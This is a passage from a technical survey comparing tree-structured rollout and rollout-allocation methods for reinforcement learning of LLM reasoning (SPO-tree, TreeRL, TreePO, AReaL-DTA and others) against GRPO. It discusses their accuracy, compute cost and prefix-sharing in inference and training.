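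Some responses and value estimates therefore come from a model several iterations old. Guo and colleagues report that PPO's limit on probability changes affected about 10% of the update throughout, and take this as evidence that the older responses do little harm.

The buffer mixes the questions but does not add new ones. SPO-tree uses 16 new questions per iteration, compared with 64 in Guo and colleagues' GRPO runs. They list this imbalance among the method's limitations, because spreading a tree over more iterations would make its responses too outdated for PPO.

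### Results against GRPO

On GSM8K, SPO-tree reached 56.4%, almost the same as SPO-chain and well above GRPO's 45.7% without the mask. Guo and colleagues also found that SPO-chain was clearly more accurate than GRPO after the same wall-clock time and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

For longer reasoning, Segment Policy Optimization trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on MATH, first with the prompt and response limited to a combined context of about 2,000 tokens (2K), and then with 4K. Throughout the 2K stage, SPO-tree was ahead of GRPO for the same wall-clock time. The comparison slightly favours SPO-tree, because the measured time includes an evaluation after every ten iterations, and GRPO's iterations should be shorter, so it would be evaluated more often. If responses are 2,000 tokens long, GRPO's 512 responses per iteration take about 1 million tokens and SPO-tree's 16 trees about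 3.2 million.

The final models were then tested on MATH500 with three context limits:

| Context limit in the test | Starting model | GRPO | SPO-tree | SPO-tree's lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% | 11.6 points |
| 4K | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% | 7.6 points |
| 32K | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.8 points |

At 32K, the lead is four problems out of 500. The starting model already solves 83.8% of the problems at that length, so SPO-tree mostly taught it to finish sooner. Guo and colleagues also attribute the gains to shorter solutions. This is useful, since SPO-tree at 4K comes within a point of the starting model at 32K, but it is little evidence that step values helped the model solve problems it could not solve before. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems, both methods scored 33.3% at 32K.

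The length of the training context may matter more than the method in this comparison. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model and used GRPO with more data and contexts of up to 24K tokens, scored 87.8% on MATH500 when evaluated with a 32K context but 53.8% with a 2K context. The GRPO model in the table was also trained without the probability mask, and the mask accounted for most of SPO-chain's lead on GSM8K.

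### Longer responses

Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of the long-reasoning experiments because they considered it too inefficient to be practical there. They give no timings, but the token formula supports their judgment if VinePPO values every line. With nine rollouts per prefix, a 2,000-token response split into 30-token steps needs about 610,000 extra tokens. Generating that many for each of 512 responses would take nearly three hours per update at the speed Kazemnejad and colleagues reported for eight H100s, and Guo and colleagues used a single A100.

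The argument is weaker against separate rollouts from fewer prefixes. Running nine rollouts from each of the points where SPO-tree branches (the prompt, token 600 and token 1,200) takes 37,800 extra tokens per response. The 3.2 million tokens that SPO-tree uses per iteration would cover about 80 responses valued this way. Such a run would have been feasible and would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the tree.

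Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, extend the objection to SPO. They consider both VinePPO and SPO prohibitively expensive for modern long reasoning, and note that SPO's experiments stopped at 4K. Their claim about expense is a judgement they did not measure, and the experiments in *GraphPO* are evidence against it. Those experiments include SPO runs with a 16K context on a 7-billion-parameter model. SPO and GRPO had the same budget, about as many tokens per prompt as 64 separate responses. SPO scored 62.6% on AIME 2024 against GRPO's 57.2%, and 92.8% on MATH500 against 93.5%. Over five benchmarks, SPO averaged 60.3% and GRPO 57.0%. SPO can therefore be trained on longer responses, at least with a budget that large.

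Qian and colleagues value only one prefix per response. They cut each response after 90% of its reasoning, run eight rollouts from there, and use the average score in place of the response's own score. The rollouts are short, so generation takes only about twice as much compute as in GRPO. The method makes the score depend less on a lucky or unlucky ending, but it does not locate the useful steps, because every token in a response still gets the same advantage.

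Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B reached 95.4% on AIME 2026 when trained with this method. GRPO reached 91.5% with 16 responses per prompt and 91.9% with 128, which took eight times as much compute per step. Each run's best checkpoint was chosen by its scores on the AIME tests themselves, which inflates all three figures. Cutting at the halfway point gave 94.8%, and cutting at three quarters gave 93.8%. Cutting in the first quarter left the model worse than before training, because the rollouts then measured mainly how hard the problem was.

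## Choosing where to branch under a fixed token budget in TreeRL

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) branches where the policy was least certain what to write next, whereas SPO-tree branches at fixed token counts. The policy first finishes a few responses, then starts new ones from those uncertain points. This gives about two-thirds more complete responses than independent sampling for the same number of generated tokens. Like SPO-tree, TreeRL uses the same responses for training and for estimating values.

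### Forking finished responses

The *entropy* of a next-token choice measures its uncertainty. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. TreeRL uses a simpler measure, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token it generated. SPO-chain uses the same probability to choose its cutpoints, but it marks every token with a probability below 0.9, while TreeRL forks only at the few least probable tokens. TreeRL also skips tokens near the end of a response, where a fork would mostly repeat the answer. Common forking points include "Since", "But", "wait" and the start of a formula.

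In TreeRL's main setting, the policy generates six responses to a prompt. TreeRL picks the two most uncertain tokens in each response, and the policy generates two new continuations starting just before each of those tokens. Each original response and its branches form a tree with five complete responses, for a total of 30 across the six trees.

The forks fall roughly evenly along the responses, so a new branch is on average half as long as a full response. Six full responses and 24 half-length branches therefore take as many tokens as 18 full responses. This is consistent with measurements on 500 problems from the competition benchmark Omni-MATH, where the trees took 22,268 tokens per problem, 12% more than the 19,858 taken by 16 independent responses.

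Hou and colleagues compared the methods by the share of problems with at least one correct response:

| Sampling method | Responses | Tokens per problem | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 19,858 | 52.4% |
| Forks at random tokens | 30 | 24,213 | 54.8% |
| Forks at uncertain tokens | 30 | 22,268 | 56.9% |
| Independent | 64 | 79,367 | 67.4% |

Going from 16 to 64 independent responses adds 15 points, or 7.5 per doubling. At that rate, the 30 responses forked at uncertain tokens perform about as well as 24 independent ones but use only as many tokens as 18. The randomly forked ones perform about as well as 20 and use as many tokens as 19.5, so nearly all of the gain at this budget depends on where the forks are.

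One other setting solved more problems with fewer tokens. With five trees, two rounds of one fork each, and three branches per fork, the policy solved 58.6% of the problems using 21,895 tokens. But the second round cannot start until the first has finished, and Hou and colleagues chose the setting that needs only one round.

Hou and colleagues also tried classical Monte Carlo tree search, which builds each answer step by step. It solved fewer problems than independent sampling with the same token budget, and it fell further behind TreeRL's search as the budget grew. They attribute this to the many short rounds of generation, which current inference software handles inefficiently. That explains lost time better than it explains fewer solved problems. Classical search probably also does worse because it favours branches that already look successful, and a second correct answer to the same problem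 doesn't increase the number of problems solved.

### Values from three to five leaves

A complete response is a *leaf* of its tree. TreeRL sets the value of a segment to the share of correct responses among the leaves below it, and computes two advantages from that value:

global advantage = value of the segment − share of correct responses among all 30

local advantage = value of the segment − value of its parent segment

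TreeRL's training signal for a segment is the sum of its global and local advantages, divided by the square root of the number of leaves below the segment. The local advantage is the usual step advantage.

Suppose 12 of the 30 responses are correct, an average of 0.4. In one tree, the original response and both branches from its second fork are correct, but both branches from its first fork are wrong.

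| Segment | Leaves | Value | Global | Local | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first fork | 5 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.18 |
| First fork to second fork | 3 | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.58 |
| Each ending after the second fork | 1 | 1.0 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Each new branch from the first fork | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.00 |

The middle segment changed the value in this tree, and its local advantage reflects that. The three endings did not change the value, yet they get a slightly stronger signal than the middle segment. For an ending, the global advantage is the score minus the group mean, which is GRPO's advantage before scaling. TreeRL therefore keeps uniform credit and adds step-level credit to it.

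Training treats the 30 responses as separate sequences, so the first segment appears five times. Dividing by the square root partly compensates for this repetition. The five copies at 0.18 each add up to 0.89, which is still more than twice the undivided signal of 0.4.

The value estimates are very noisy. At a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.29 with three leaves and at least 0.22 with five. The inner values of a 6-6-6 tree, by comparison, are estimated from six and 36 leaves. The formula for choosing forks may also introduce a small bias, because the original response always continues from a fork with a token that the model considered unlikely. That continuation is therefore not a typical sample, but it supplies one of the three leaves below the second fork.

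### Equal generation, unequal training

Hou and colleagues trained each of three models in two ways, with trees and with 16 independent responses per prompt. The table gives the average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark.

| Starting model | Before training | Independent responses | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B, fine-tuned | 24.7% | 27.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 36.0% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
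| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.6% | 64.5% | 65.8% |

Each update used 16 prompts, so TreeRL trained on 480 sequences and the baseline on 256. Generation takes nearly the same compute for both, but training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so a TreeRL update takes about 1.7 times as much compute as a baseline update. Training software that processes each shared prefix only once would remove most of the difference.

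When Hou and colleagues trained the Qwen model on only 16 of the 30 responses, its average score fell by 3.2 points, to just below the baseline's 41.6%. Removing the local advantage while keeping all 30 responses lowered the score by only 1.3 points. These results suggest that TreeRL helps mainly by providing more training text per generated token, and that the step values contribute less.

### Fixed responses in TreeAdv

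*TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the number of responses instead of the number of tokens. It arranges 16 responses per prompt into four trees, so it trains on as many sequences as GRPO does. It forks where the entropy exceeds a threshold that falls from 1.4 to 1.0 during training, but never at formatting symbols.

Each token gets the average GRPO advantage of all the responses that contain it. This equals TreeRL's global advantage divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with no local term. In the example above, the middle segment and the three endings would all get the same credit.

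In 12 pairs of runs on Qwen3 models, Cao and colleagues compared their method with either GRPO or GSPO, a GRPO variant that applies its limit on probability changes to whole responses. Their method's average score over ten benchmarks was higher in every pair, by 0.3 to 3.1 points. They chose each run's best checkpoint by its benchmark scores, which inflates both averages in each pair. The GRPO scores used as the baseline for the largest gain match those listed elsewhere for another method, DAPO, on all ten benchmarks, which suggests a copying error.

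With the total still at 16 responses, a single tree worked best for a model already trained to follow instructions, while four trees worked best for a base model. Cao and colleagues suggest that base models need more variety at the start of a response, and that instruction-following models benefit more from the less noisy comparisons that long shared prefixes allow.

TreeRL did poorly in tests by Cao and colleagues. It reached 20.6% with Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 31.0% for GRPO, and raised the scores of two instruction-tuned models by only 0.3 points each. The reductions in token use they report are for the trained model's answers in tests, not for the compute used in training. They acknowledge that using shared prefixes to shorten training time may require careful engineering.

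### Equal tokens, twice the hours

*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (September 2026) reports the missing timings. It introduces a tree method, DATPO, and compares it with others at similar numbers of generated tokens. One of these, AttnRL, chooses where to branch by how strongly later text attends to a step. Each run used one A100 processor.

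| Method | Tokens per question | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,756 | 26.3 hours |
| TreeRL | 11,030 | 56.2 hours |
| AttnRL | 8,807 | 55.5 hours |
| DATPO | 8,952 | 60.3 hours |

DATPO generated 2% more tokens than GRPO but took 2.3 times as long. The paper attributes the extra time to waiting for the first responses to finish. Hou and colleagues also describe their search as about twice as slow as independent sampling.

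Waiting probably explains only part of the extra time. The total times are consistent with one pass over the 12,000 training problems, or 750 updates, which gives about 126 seconds per GRPO update. A DATPO update took 300 seconds, half of it in a component labelled "policy", which is presumably generation. The other 150 seconds, spent mostly on updating the weights, are already longer than a whole GRPO update. Training on a tree's many pieces must therefore also account for much of the slowdown, so faster branching alone would not make DATPO as fast as GRPO.

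The paper also reran TreeRL on two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. TreeRL's average accuracy was 1.0 and 0.2 points higher than GRPO's, smaller gains than Hou and colleagues found, and it used 26% more tokens. DATPO beat GRPO by 1.7 and 1.2 points. GRPO could have done more than twice as much training in the same time, so neither result shows that trees are a better use of processor time.

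DATPO changes where the forks go because uncertain tokens tend to cluster, so several forks can land in one sentence while the rest of the response gets none. In the paper's measurements, 23.6% of pairs of forks chosen by token entropy were no more than 5% of the response's length apart, compared with 8.9% for random forks. Forks that close together also give a nearly useless step value, because the segment between them seldom changes the outcome by more than the noise.

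DATPO averages the entropy over each sentence and forks at the start of the most uncertain sentences. In a test on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, with 17 responses per problem, this method solved 17.3% of the problems at least once, compared with 12.0% for token entropy, 10.0% for random forks and 13.3% for evenly spaced forks. Choosing forks by token entropy but forcing them apart solved up to 15.3%, so spacing accounts for much of the improvement. The differences are small (5.3 points is 1.6 problems), though each figure averages five repetitions. In full training runs, token entropy did no better than random forks on MATH500, scoring 61.3% compared with 61.5%, while sentence entropy scored 63.5%.

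### Trees whose leaves all agree

Like a GRPO group, a tree teaches nothing if all its responses get the same score, wherever the forks are. Singh, Dahiya and Goyal (2026), in *CATPO*, call such trees "dead". Their method, released in June, scores every tree by

p × (1 − p) × (1 − ρ²),

where p is the share of correct leaves and ρ is the correlation between how probable the policy found each segment and how valuable the segment turned out to be. The score is low if the leaves nearly all agree, or if the policy already prefers the better segments. Training weights each tree by its score. On 50 trees, the score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the size of the update that the tree produced.

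CATPO tries to repair trees in which nearly every leaf is wrong. It finds the earliest point from which all branches fail, prompts the policy to criticise the partial solution, and has it write four new continuations using the criticism. The score improved in 88.1% of the trees treated this way.

However, the repaired values are no longer on-policy estimates. The new continuations come from a model that has read a criticism, but they enter the tree as ordinary continuations of the failed prefix. A step from which the unaided policy would always fail can therefore receive a positive value, which could reward the mistake that the criticism identified.

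On four mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with CATPO averaged 37.5%. TreeRPO, which uses the same kind of tree without scores or repairs, reached 35.6%, and GRPO reached 32.7%. Only the comparison with TreeRPO is close to fair on compute. The trees split eight ways at up to three levels, with up to 384 tokens per segment, so a single prompt can take 584 segments and about 224,000 tokens. GRPO's eight responses could take at most about 9,200. The actual difference is smaller because most solutions end before the third level, but Singh and colleagues did not match the token budgets. They also did not test the repairs and the weighting separately, so it is unclear which produced the gain.

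### Which prompts deserve rollouts

A system can repair a dead tree only after the policy has generated the tokens. It can instead decide beforehand how many responses each prompt should get. If the policy solves a prompt 2% or 98% of the time, there is an 85% chance that eight responses all get the same score, which wastes the group. If it solves the prompt 50% of the time, that chance is under 1%.

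Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, choose how many responses to sample for each prompt by minimizing the variance of the update. They analyze a version of GRPO that leaves a response's own score out of its baseline and does not divide by the standard deviation. In this version, a prompt with success rate p and n responses adds variance proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1). For a fixed total number of responses, the variance summed over prompts is smallest when n − 1 is proportional to √(p(1 − p)).

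For three prompts with success rates of 50%, 10% and 2% and a budget of 24 responses, the rule assigns about 12, 8 and 4 responses, which lowers the total variance by 18% compared with 8 each. A prompt with a success rate of 20% still gets about 80% as many responses as one at 50%, and only prompts with success rates close to 0% or 100% lose most of their share.

The success rates are unknown before sampling, so the method, called VIP, predicts them. It assumes that similar prompts have similar success rates and corrects its predictions after every update. Prediction and allocation add about 1% to the training time.

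At equal budgets, VIP raised the average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 in 19 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in three. On AIME 2024, one 7-billion-parameter run with VIP scored 23.7% with an average of eight responses per prompt, while uniform allocation scored 19.0% with either eight or 16. Because doubling the responses did not improve uniform allocation's score, this result does not show that VIP halves the number of rollouts needed. The runs are evidently too noisy to estimate how many rollouts VIP saves from its gain in accuracy.

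Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the opposite rule in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*. Their method, AdaRoll-GRPO, moves rollouts from medium-difficulty prompts that have already produced both a success and a failure to prompts whose responses have so far all succeeded or all failed. It usually aims to maximize the smallest score variance in the batch. With Llama 3.2 3B, more than 28% of the MATH training questions needed at least eight attempts to produce a correct answer, so a uniform group of eight would often contain no correct answer to these questions.

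AdaRoll-GRPO outperformed uniform allocation in all 42 comparisons, for example scoring 48.6% rather than 42.6% on MATH500 with Llama 3.1 8B. Its objective also allocates many rollouts to questions that the policy always solves, in order to find a single failure. VIP would allocate the fewest rollouts to these questions.

The disagreement comes partly from the two methods' different aims. VIP minimises noise across the whole batch and ignores how much the model could learn from a rare success. AdaRoll-GRPO tries to get some signal from every question. GRPO's division by the standard deviation favours the second aim, because it makes the squared advantages in any group with both successes and failures add up to the number of responses. A group with one success in 16 responses then has the same total squared advantage as a group with eight. The division cannot be the whole explanation, since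 AdaRoll-GRPO also helped a GRPO variant without it.

AdaRoll-GRPO matches the number of rollouts but not the running time. It chooses each rollout after seeing the previous result, so following the method exactly requires each processor to generate its rollouts one after another. Its table of decisions also grows quickly with batch size, which limited the Llama 3.1 8B runs to four prompts at a time.

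DATPO adapts to difficulty with much less waiting. It writes four responses to each prompt and expands the tree according to how many are correct. The tree ends up with 52 responses if none are correct, and with 40, 20, 8 or 4 if one, two, three or four are correct. An earlier experiment in the same paper supports generating fewer responses for easy prompts. When GRPO trained on problems that the model usually solved, raising the group size from 4 to 16 increased the training time from 5.0 to 16.4 hours and reduced the share of test problems that the model could solve at least once in 256 attempts. When it trained on hard problems, the same change increased that share. However, the hard problems had between one and four correct answers in 12 attempts, so the experiment does not cover success rates near zero, where VIP and AdaRoll-GRPO disagree most.

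### Prompts and prefixes

VIP and AdaRoll-GRPO decide only how many whole responses each prompt gets, and every token in a response still receives the same advantage. Their rules do not apply directly to prefixes. A prompt with a success rate near 0.5 is useful because some of its responses succeed and others fail, but a precise estimate of a prefix's value near 0.5 may be of little use, even though it takes the most rollouts. In the invented solution about the multiples of 2 and 5, the value is 0.4 both before and after the second step, so rollouts at those two prefixes would have mixed results and would show only that the step did not change the value.

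The reverse can happen on a hard prompt. Suppose the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, but one unusual step raises the value to 0.3. Eight more responses from the prompt have only a 15% chance of including a success, while eight rollouts from just after the step have a 94% chance. But the policy can reach such a step in at most one response in 15, so a method that forks existing responses will seldom find it unless it first samples enough responses from the prompt.

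## Computing shared prefixes once in TreePO and AReaL-DTA

Every method so far that estimates step values by rollouts starts several continuations from the same prefix. Without special software, the hardware processes that prefix separately for each continuation, once during generation and again if the model trains on that continuation. An *inference engine*, the program that runs a model to generate text, can keep one copy of the prefix's KV cache for all the continuations. Training software can't use that cache, because the update also has to pass gradients back through the prefix. TreePO arranges generation so that responses share more of their text, and AReaL-DTA avoids repeated processing of shared prefixes during training.

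### One cache for many rollouts

vLLM, a widely used inference engine, stores the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens. As Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *PrefixBench-H100*, describe, it compares the blocks of a new prompt with those in memory and reuses the ones that match. Nine rollouts from one prefix can then read the same stored blocks, and each adds its own blocks only for the tokens it writes. For the first section's 16,000-token prefix, that means about 5 GiB in total instead of 45.

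When memory runs out, the engine deletes the blocks that have gone unused for longest, and the model has to process that text again if a later rollout needs it. Shewale and colleagues tested this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on one Nvidia H100, with room for 79,280 tokens in the cache. With four different prefixes of 8,192 tokens, the engine found 88.9% of its input in the cache, close to the 91.7% possible with unlimited memory. Sixteen prefixes needed 1.7 times the available room, and the share fell to 46.6%, compared with 66.7% possible with unlimited memory. With 128 prefixes, the share was 5.6%.

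A batch of 512 responses with 16,000 tokens each would need about 100 times that much memory. An engine can reduce this by finishing the rollouts for one response before starting the next. Every prefix of a response is contained in the longest one, so the engine then needs to keep only that response's cache and whatever the current rollouts have written. This is harder for tree searches that jump between branches. For these, *ArborKV* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full cache only for the branch being extended and parts of it for the others. If the search returns to a trimmed branch, the engine reprocesses its text in one pass. This cut peak cache memory by up to a factor of four with little loss of accuracy.

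Each training update also invalidates the cache, but this has little effect on step-value estimation because on-policy rollouts from a prefix all belong to the same update.

The time caching saves depends on how the requests arrive. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) found almost no saving for a group of identical prompts sent together, because the engine already shared the work of reading the prompt within the batch. The saving was 0.5% for short conversations and reached 26% of generation time when successive batches reused a prefix of about 1,500 tokens. VinePPO's rollouts resemble this last case because they start from responses that the model finished in an earlier batch.

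*Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) found that caching sped up reasoning models with 14 billion or more parameters but slowed down 7-billion-parameter ones. Shewale and colleagues saw no such slowdown with a 7-billion-parameter model. With no shared prefix, the first token took 25.2 milliseconds with caching and 25.1 without.

### Half the tokens, an eighth of the time

With caching, the model processes the shared prefix once instead of N times but still generates N continuations, according to the compute formula in *ATPO* (2026), which applies tree search to medical dialogue. Generating each continuation also takes more compute when the prefix is longer, because every new token attends to all the tokens before it.

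One of Shewale and colleagues' tests shows how different the two parts are. They sent 40 requests, one after another, to Qwen2-7B on an H100. All the requests began with the same 8,192 tokens. Turning caching on reduced the median wait for the first token from 345 to 53 milliseconds, a factor of 6.5. But the time for all 40 requests fell only from about 62 to 52 seconds, or 16%, because most of it went to writing the answers. (The paper's text says that total time fell five- to sixfold, which contradicts its own table.)

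In the first section's long case, a 16,000-token response with 100 steps and nine rollouts per prefix, the model reads about 7.1 million tokens and writes 7.3 million without caching. The waits for the first token imply a reading speed of about 25,600 tokens per second, and VinePPO's reported speed works out to 3,750 written tokens per second per processor. At these speeds, reading would take about five minutes on one H100 and writing about 32. Caching would remove nearly half of the tokens processed but save only about an eighth of the time. It does not reduce the first section's estimate of 34 hours for a batch of such responses, because that estimate counted only writing.

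### Growing responses in rounds

The model can write less only if several responses share text that it wrote once. TreeRL and DATPO must wait for complete responses before they fork. *TreePO* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a training method that shares text without this delay.

TreePO extends all unfinished paths in rounds of fixed length, for example 14 rounds of up to 512 tokens. After each round, paths split until the tree has 16 paths, and the remaining rounds extend those 16 to the end. If some paths finish early, the others receive their share of the forks, so the batch stays large. If every path finishes before there are 16 responses, the policy restarts from a segment boundary inside a finished response. The software also stops paths that start repeating themselves.

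The saving depends on response length, as it did for SPO-tree. Suppose a tree splits in two at the prompt and again after each of the first three rounds. For 16 responses of 2,048 tokens, the model then generates 15,360 tokens instead of 32,768, a saving of 53%. For responses of 7,168 tokens, the saving is only 15%, because the 16 paths no longer share tokens after the first 1,536.

In speed tests on H100s with three 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, tree sampling completed about 40% more responses per second than independent sampling. That is about 29% less inference time, though *TreePO* elsewhere describes it as a 40% reduction. The tests used 64 responses per prompt, four times as many as in training, which allows more prefix sharing. Very short segments were slower because each new round has to resume from the existing prefix. For one of the models, throughput peaked at about 16 responses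 per prompt, then fell as the branches diverged and filled the memory.

Li, Gu and colleagues also measured GPU hours on two models they had already trained. The first model's training trees always split in the same way at the prompt, while the second's split into two to eight branches there. They measured accuracy by majority vote among 16 responses and averaged it over five mathematics benchmarks.

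| Sampling in the test | First model, accuracy | First model, GPU hours | Second model, accuracy | Second model, GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 56.9% | 5.78 | 58.2% | 6.40 |
| Tree, 2 branches per fork | 56.0% | 4.29 | 54.7% | 3.65 |
| Tree, 4 branches per fork | 57.5% | 4.82 | 57.3% | 4.56 |
| Tree, 8 branches per fork | 56.6% | 5.09 | 58.1% | 5.05 |

The trees saved between 12% and 43% of the hours. The setting that saved the most time also lost the most accuracy, 3.5 points, while eight branches per fork lost almost none. The accuracy probably fell because the responses were less diverse. With two branches per fork, all 16 responses descend from two openings of up to 2,048 tokens, so a mistake in one opening can affect half of the votes. In another test, which varied the compute budget, two branches gave the best accuracy at small budgets, and eight reached the highest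 accuracy overall.

These hours are for answering test questions, so they don't show how much time TreePO saves in training. TreePO did improve accuracy. Starting from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, GRPO reached 46.6%, and replacing its independent responses with trees raised this to 54.6%. Adding TreePO's own advantage formula raised it to 56.9% or 58.2%, depending on how the trees split at the prompt. However, tree sampling made training converge more slowly, and the segment length with the best accuracy also led to the longest responses. Both effects use up some of the compute that sharing saves.

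The advantage formula compares a response with every group of responses that shares a prefix with it. Before scaling, the advantage equals the response's score minus the average of the estimated step values along its path. As the formula is written, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so the tree makes the comparison between responses fairer but does not identify the useful steps.

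TreePO also tested giving more forks to paths whose latest segment had low probability under the policy. This produced more varied text but the lowest accuracy of the settings compared. TreeRL, which did benefit from using uncertainty to choose where to fork, forks just before an improbable token, so the policy can sample a different one. TreePO's variant forks after the improbable segment, so every new branch has to continue from it.

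Tree sampling can also save memory without saving much time. In *Long Live The Balance* (2026), a method that grows its trees over several iterations had a peak KV cache of 35.6 GB, compared with 69.8 GB for independent sampling, because it ran at most four requests per prompt at once instead of eight.

### Why training repeats the prefix

A training update processes each response twice. The *forward pass* computes the probability of every token and stores each layer's intermediate results, called activations. The *backward pass* then goes through the layers in reverse, using the activations to compute how each weight should change. Ordinary training software treats every response as a separate sequence, so if 16 responses share a prefix, it runs both passes over the prefix 16 times.

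*PrefixFlow* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an ordinary KV cache is not enough here. The tokens of a continuation attend to the prefix, so changing how the model processes the prefix would change those tokens' probabilities. The backward pass must therefore send a gradient from each continuation back into the prefix, and this gradient differs between continuations. An inference engine's cache can be read but cannot pass gradients back.

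Software can still avoid the repeated backward passes by adding up the corrections from all the continuations and running one backward pass over the prefix. The result is the same as in ordinary training, apart from rounding, because the backward pass over the prefix is linear once the forward pass is fixed. Processing the sum of the corrections therefore gives the same answer as processing each one separately and adding the results.

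This matters only for methods that train on their branches, such as SPO-tree, TreeRL and TreePO, and not for VinePPO.

### How much there is to share

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-DTA*, measure the available saving by the *compression rate*:

C = total tokens in all the sequences / unique tokens in the tree.

The shared fraction is 1 − 1/C, where C is the ratio of total tokens to unique tokens. SPO-tree's 216 responses of 150 tokens contain 32,400 tokens in total, of which 20,700 are unique. This gives C = 1.57, so 36% of the processing is repeated. If the time per token stayed the same, sharing could make the update at most 1.57 times faster.

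These counts leave out the prompt. Adding a 100-token prompt to every response brings the total to 54,000 tokens and the unique count to 20,800, which raises C to 2.6. Long responses gain much less from a shared prompt. Li, He and colleagues found that the prompt made up 2.3% to 8.0% of the tokens in a set of mathematics and programming responses. Sharing an 8% prompt gives a compression rate of at most 1.09, however many responses share it.

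### One packed sequence and its memory problem

The direct way to process each token once is to pack the whole tree into a single sequence and use a *tree attention mask*, a table of which earlier tokens each token may attend to. Suppose a 60-token prefix has two different endings of 90 tokens each. The two responses take 300 tokens separately and 240 packed together. The first token of the second ending is number 151 in the packed sequence, but the mask lets it attend only to the prefix and itself. It must also keep its original position number, 61, because the model uses position numbers to compute the distance between tokens.

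The computation is then correct, but the activations of every packed token must stay in memory until the backward pass. For the SPO tree, that is 20,700 tokens at once, although no single response is longer than 150 tokens. Irregular masks also use the hardware less efficiently than ordinary attention, in which every token attends to all the tokens before it.

If the tree does not fit in memory, the software has to split it and process some prefixes again. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) gives an example from a related task, in which a second model scores eight alternative tokens at about 3,200 points in a 16,000-token response. Packed into one sequence, the response and alternatives would take about 41,600 tokens. The software instead split the alternatives into eight parts and attached each to a copy of the full response, for a total of about 154,000 tokens.

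### Walking the tree one branch at a time

AReaL-DTA avoids both problems by never building the whole tree in memory. It is an extension of AReaL, a training system in which some processors generate responses while others update the model. It visits the tree depth-first, going down one branch to its end before starting the next:

1. The forward pass processes the shared prefix and then the first ending.
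2. At the end of the response, the software computes the training signal and immediately runs the backward pass over that ending. It stores the correction for the prefix and deletes the ending's activations.
3. It returns to the fork and does the same for the next ending, using the stored prefix.
4. After the last ending, it runs the backward pass over the prefix with the sum of all the corrections.

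Memory use then depends on the length of the longest response, not the size of the tree. Because the software handles one path at a time, it can also use ordinary attention routines. For long endings, it runs the backward pass in chunks of 2,048 tokens and recomputes each chunk's activations just before using them. The extra forward passes that prepare the cache for these chunks took about 7% of training time.

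The pseudocode that Zhang, Yang and colleagues publish for AReaL-DTA runs the backward pass over each segment only once, after the last branch that needs it. This does not support the claim by Li, He and colleagues that AReaL-DTA still repeats the backward pass over the prefix for every ending.

With several processors, the software has to divide the tree among them, and two processors that need the same prefix each compute it. AReaL-DTA lists the responses in tree order and cuts the list into consecutive groups with similar numbers of unique tokens. Without this step, performance fell by about 12%.

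### Where the speedups come from

The main tests used τ²-bench, in which an agent with tools deals with a user over many turns. Each turn's sequence repeats the instructions and the conversation so far, which gave a compression rate of 9.43. On a single Nvidia H800, AReaL-DTA trained up to 8.31 times as fast as ordinary training and 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as a tree attention mask. Using the mask required splitting large trees, which lowered its effective compression rate to 7.47. Part of the gain is possible without a tree method, since merging sequences that were entirely contained in longer ones gave a speedup of 1.67.

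On eight H800 GPUs, AReaL-DTA's overall throughput was 1.28 times AReaL's with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.28 times with an 8-billion-parameter one. Most of the gain came from moving GPUs from training to generation. AReaL worked best with two GPUs generating and six training, and AReaL-DTA with five generating and three training. With AReaL's split, AReaL-DTA would have raised throughput by only 9% and 22%, because training was no longer the bottleneck.

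Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested workloads with little prefix sharing. The table gives AReaL-DTA's training speed on one processor as a multiple of AReaL's.

| Workload | Compression rate | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench without the common instructions | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| AIME | 1.008 | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

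Sharing can't explain the AIME row, since less than 1% of its tokens are repeated. Memory is a better explanation. The tests in that row, and those of the 14-billion-parameter model in the other two rows, used activation recomputation, which saves memory by discarding activations and computing them again. All of AReaL-DTA's gains in the table are in those six cases, and it was always slower without recomputation.

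Excluding the prompt, SPO-tree's compression rate is 1.57, close to the rate in the first row. Its responses are much shorter than the 1,600-token sequences tested there, so the overhead per token is higher. AReaL-DTA would therefore probably have slowed down the update for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K, even though 36% of the tokens were repeated.

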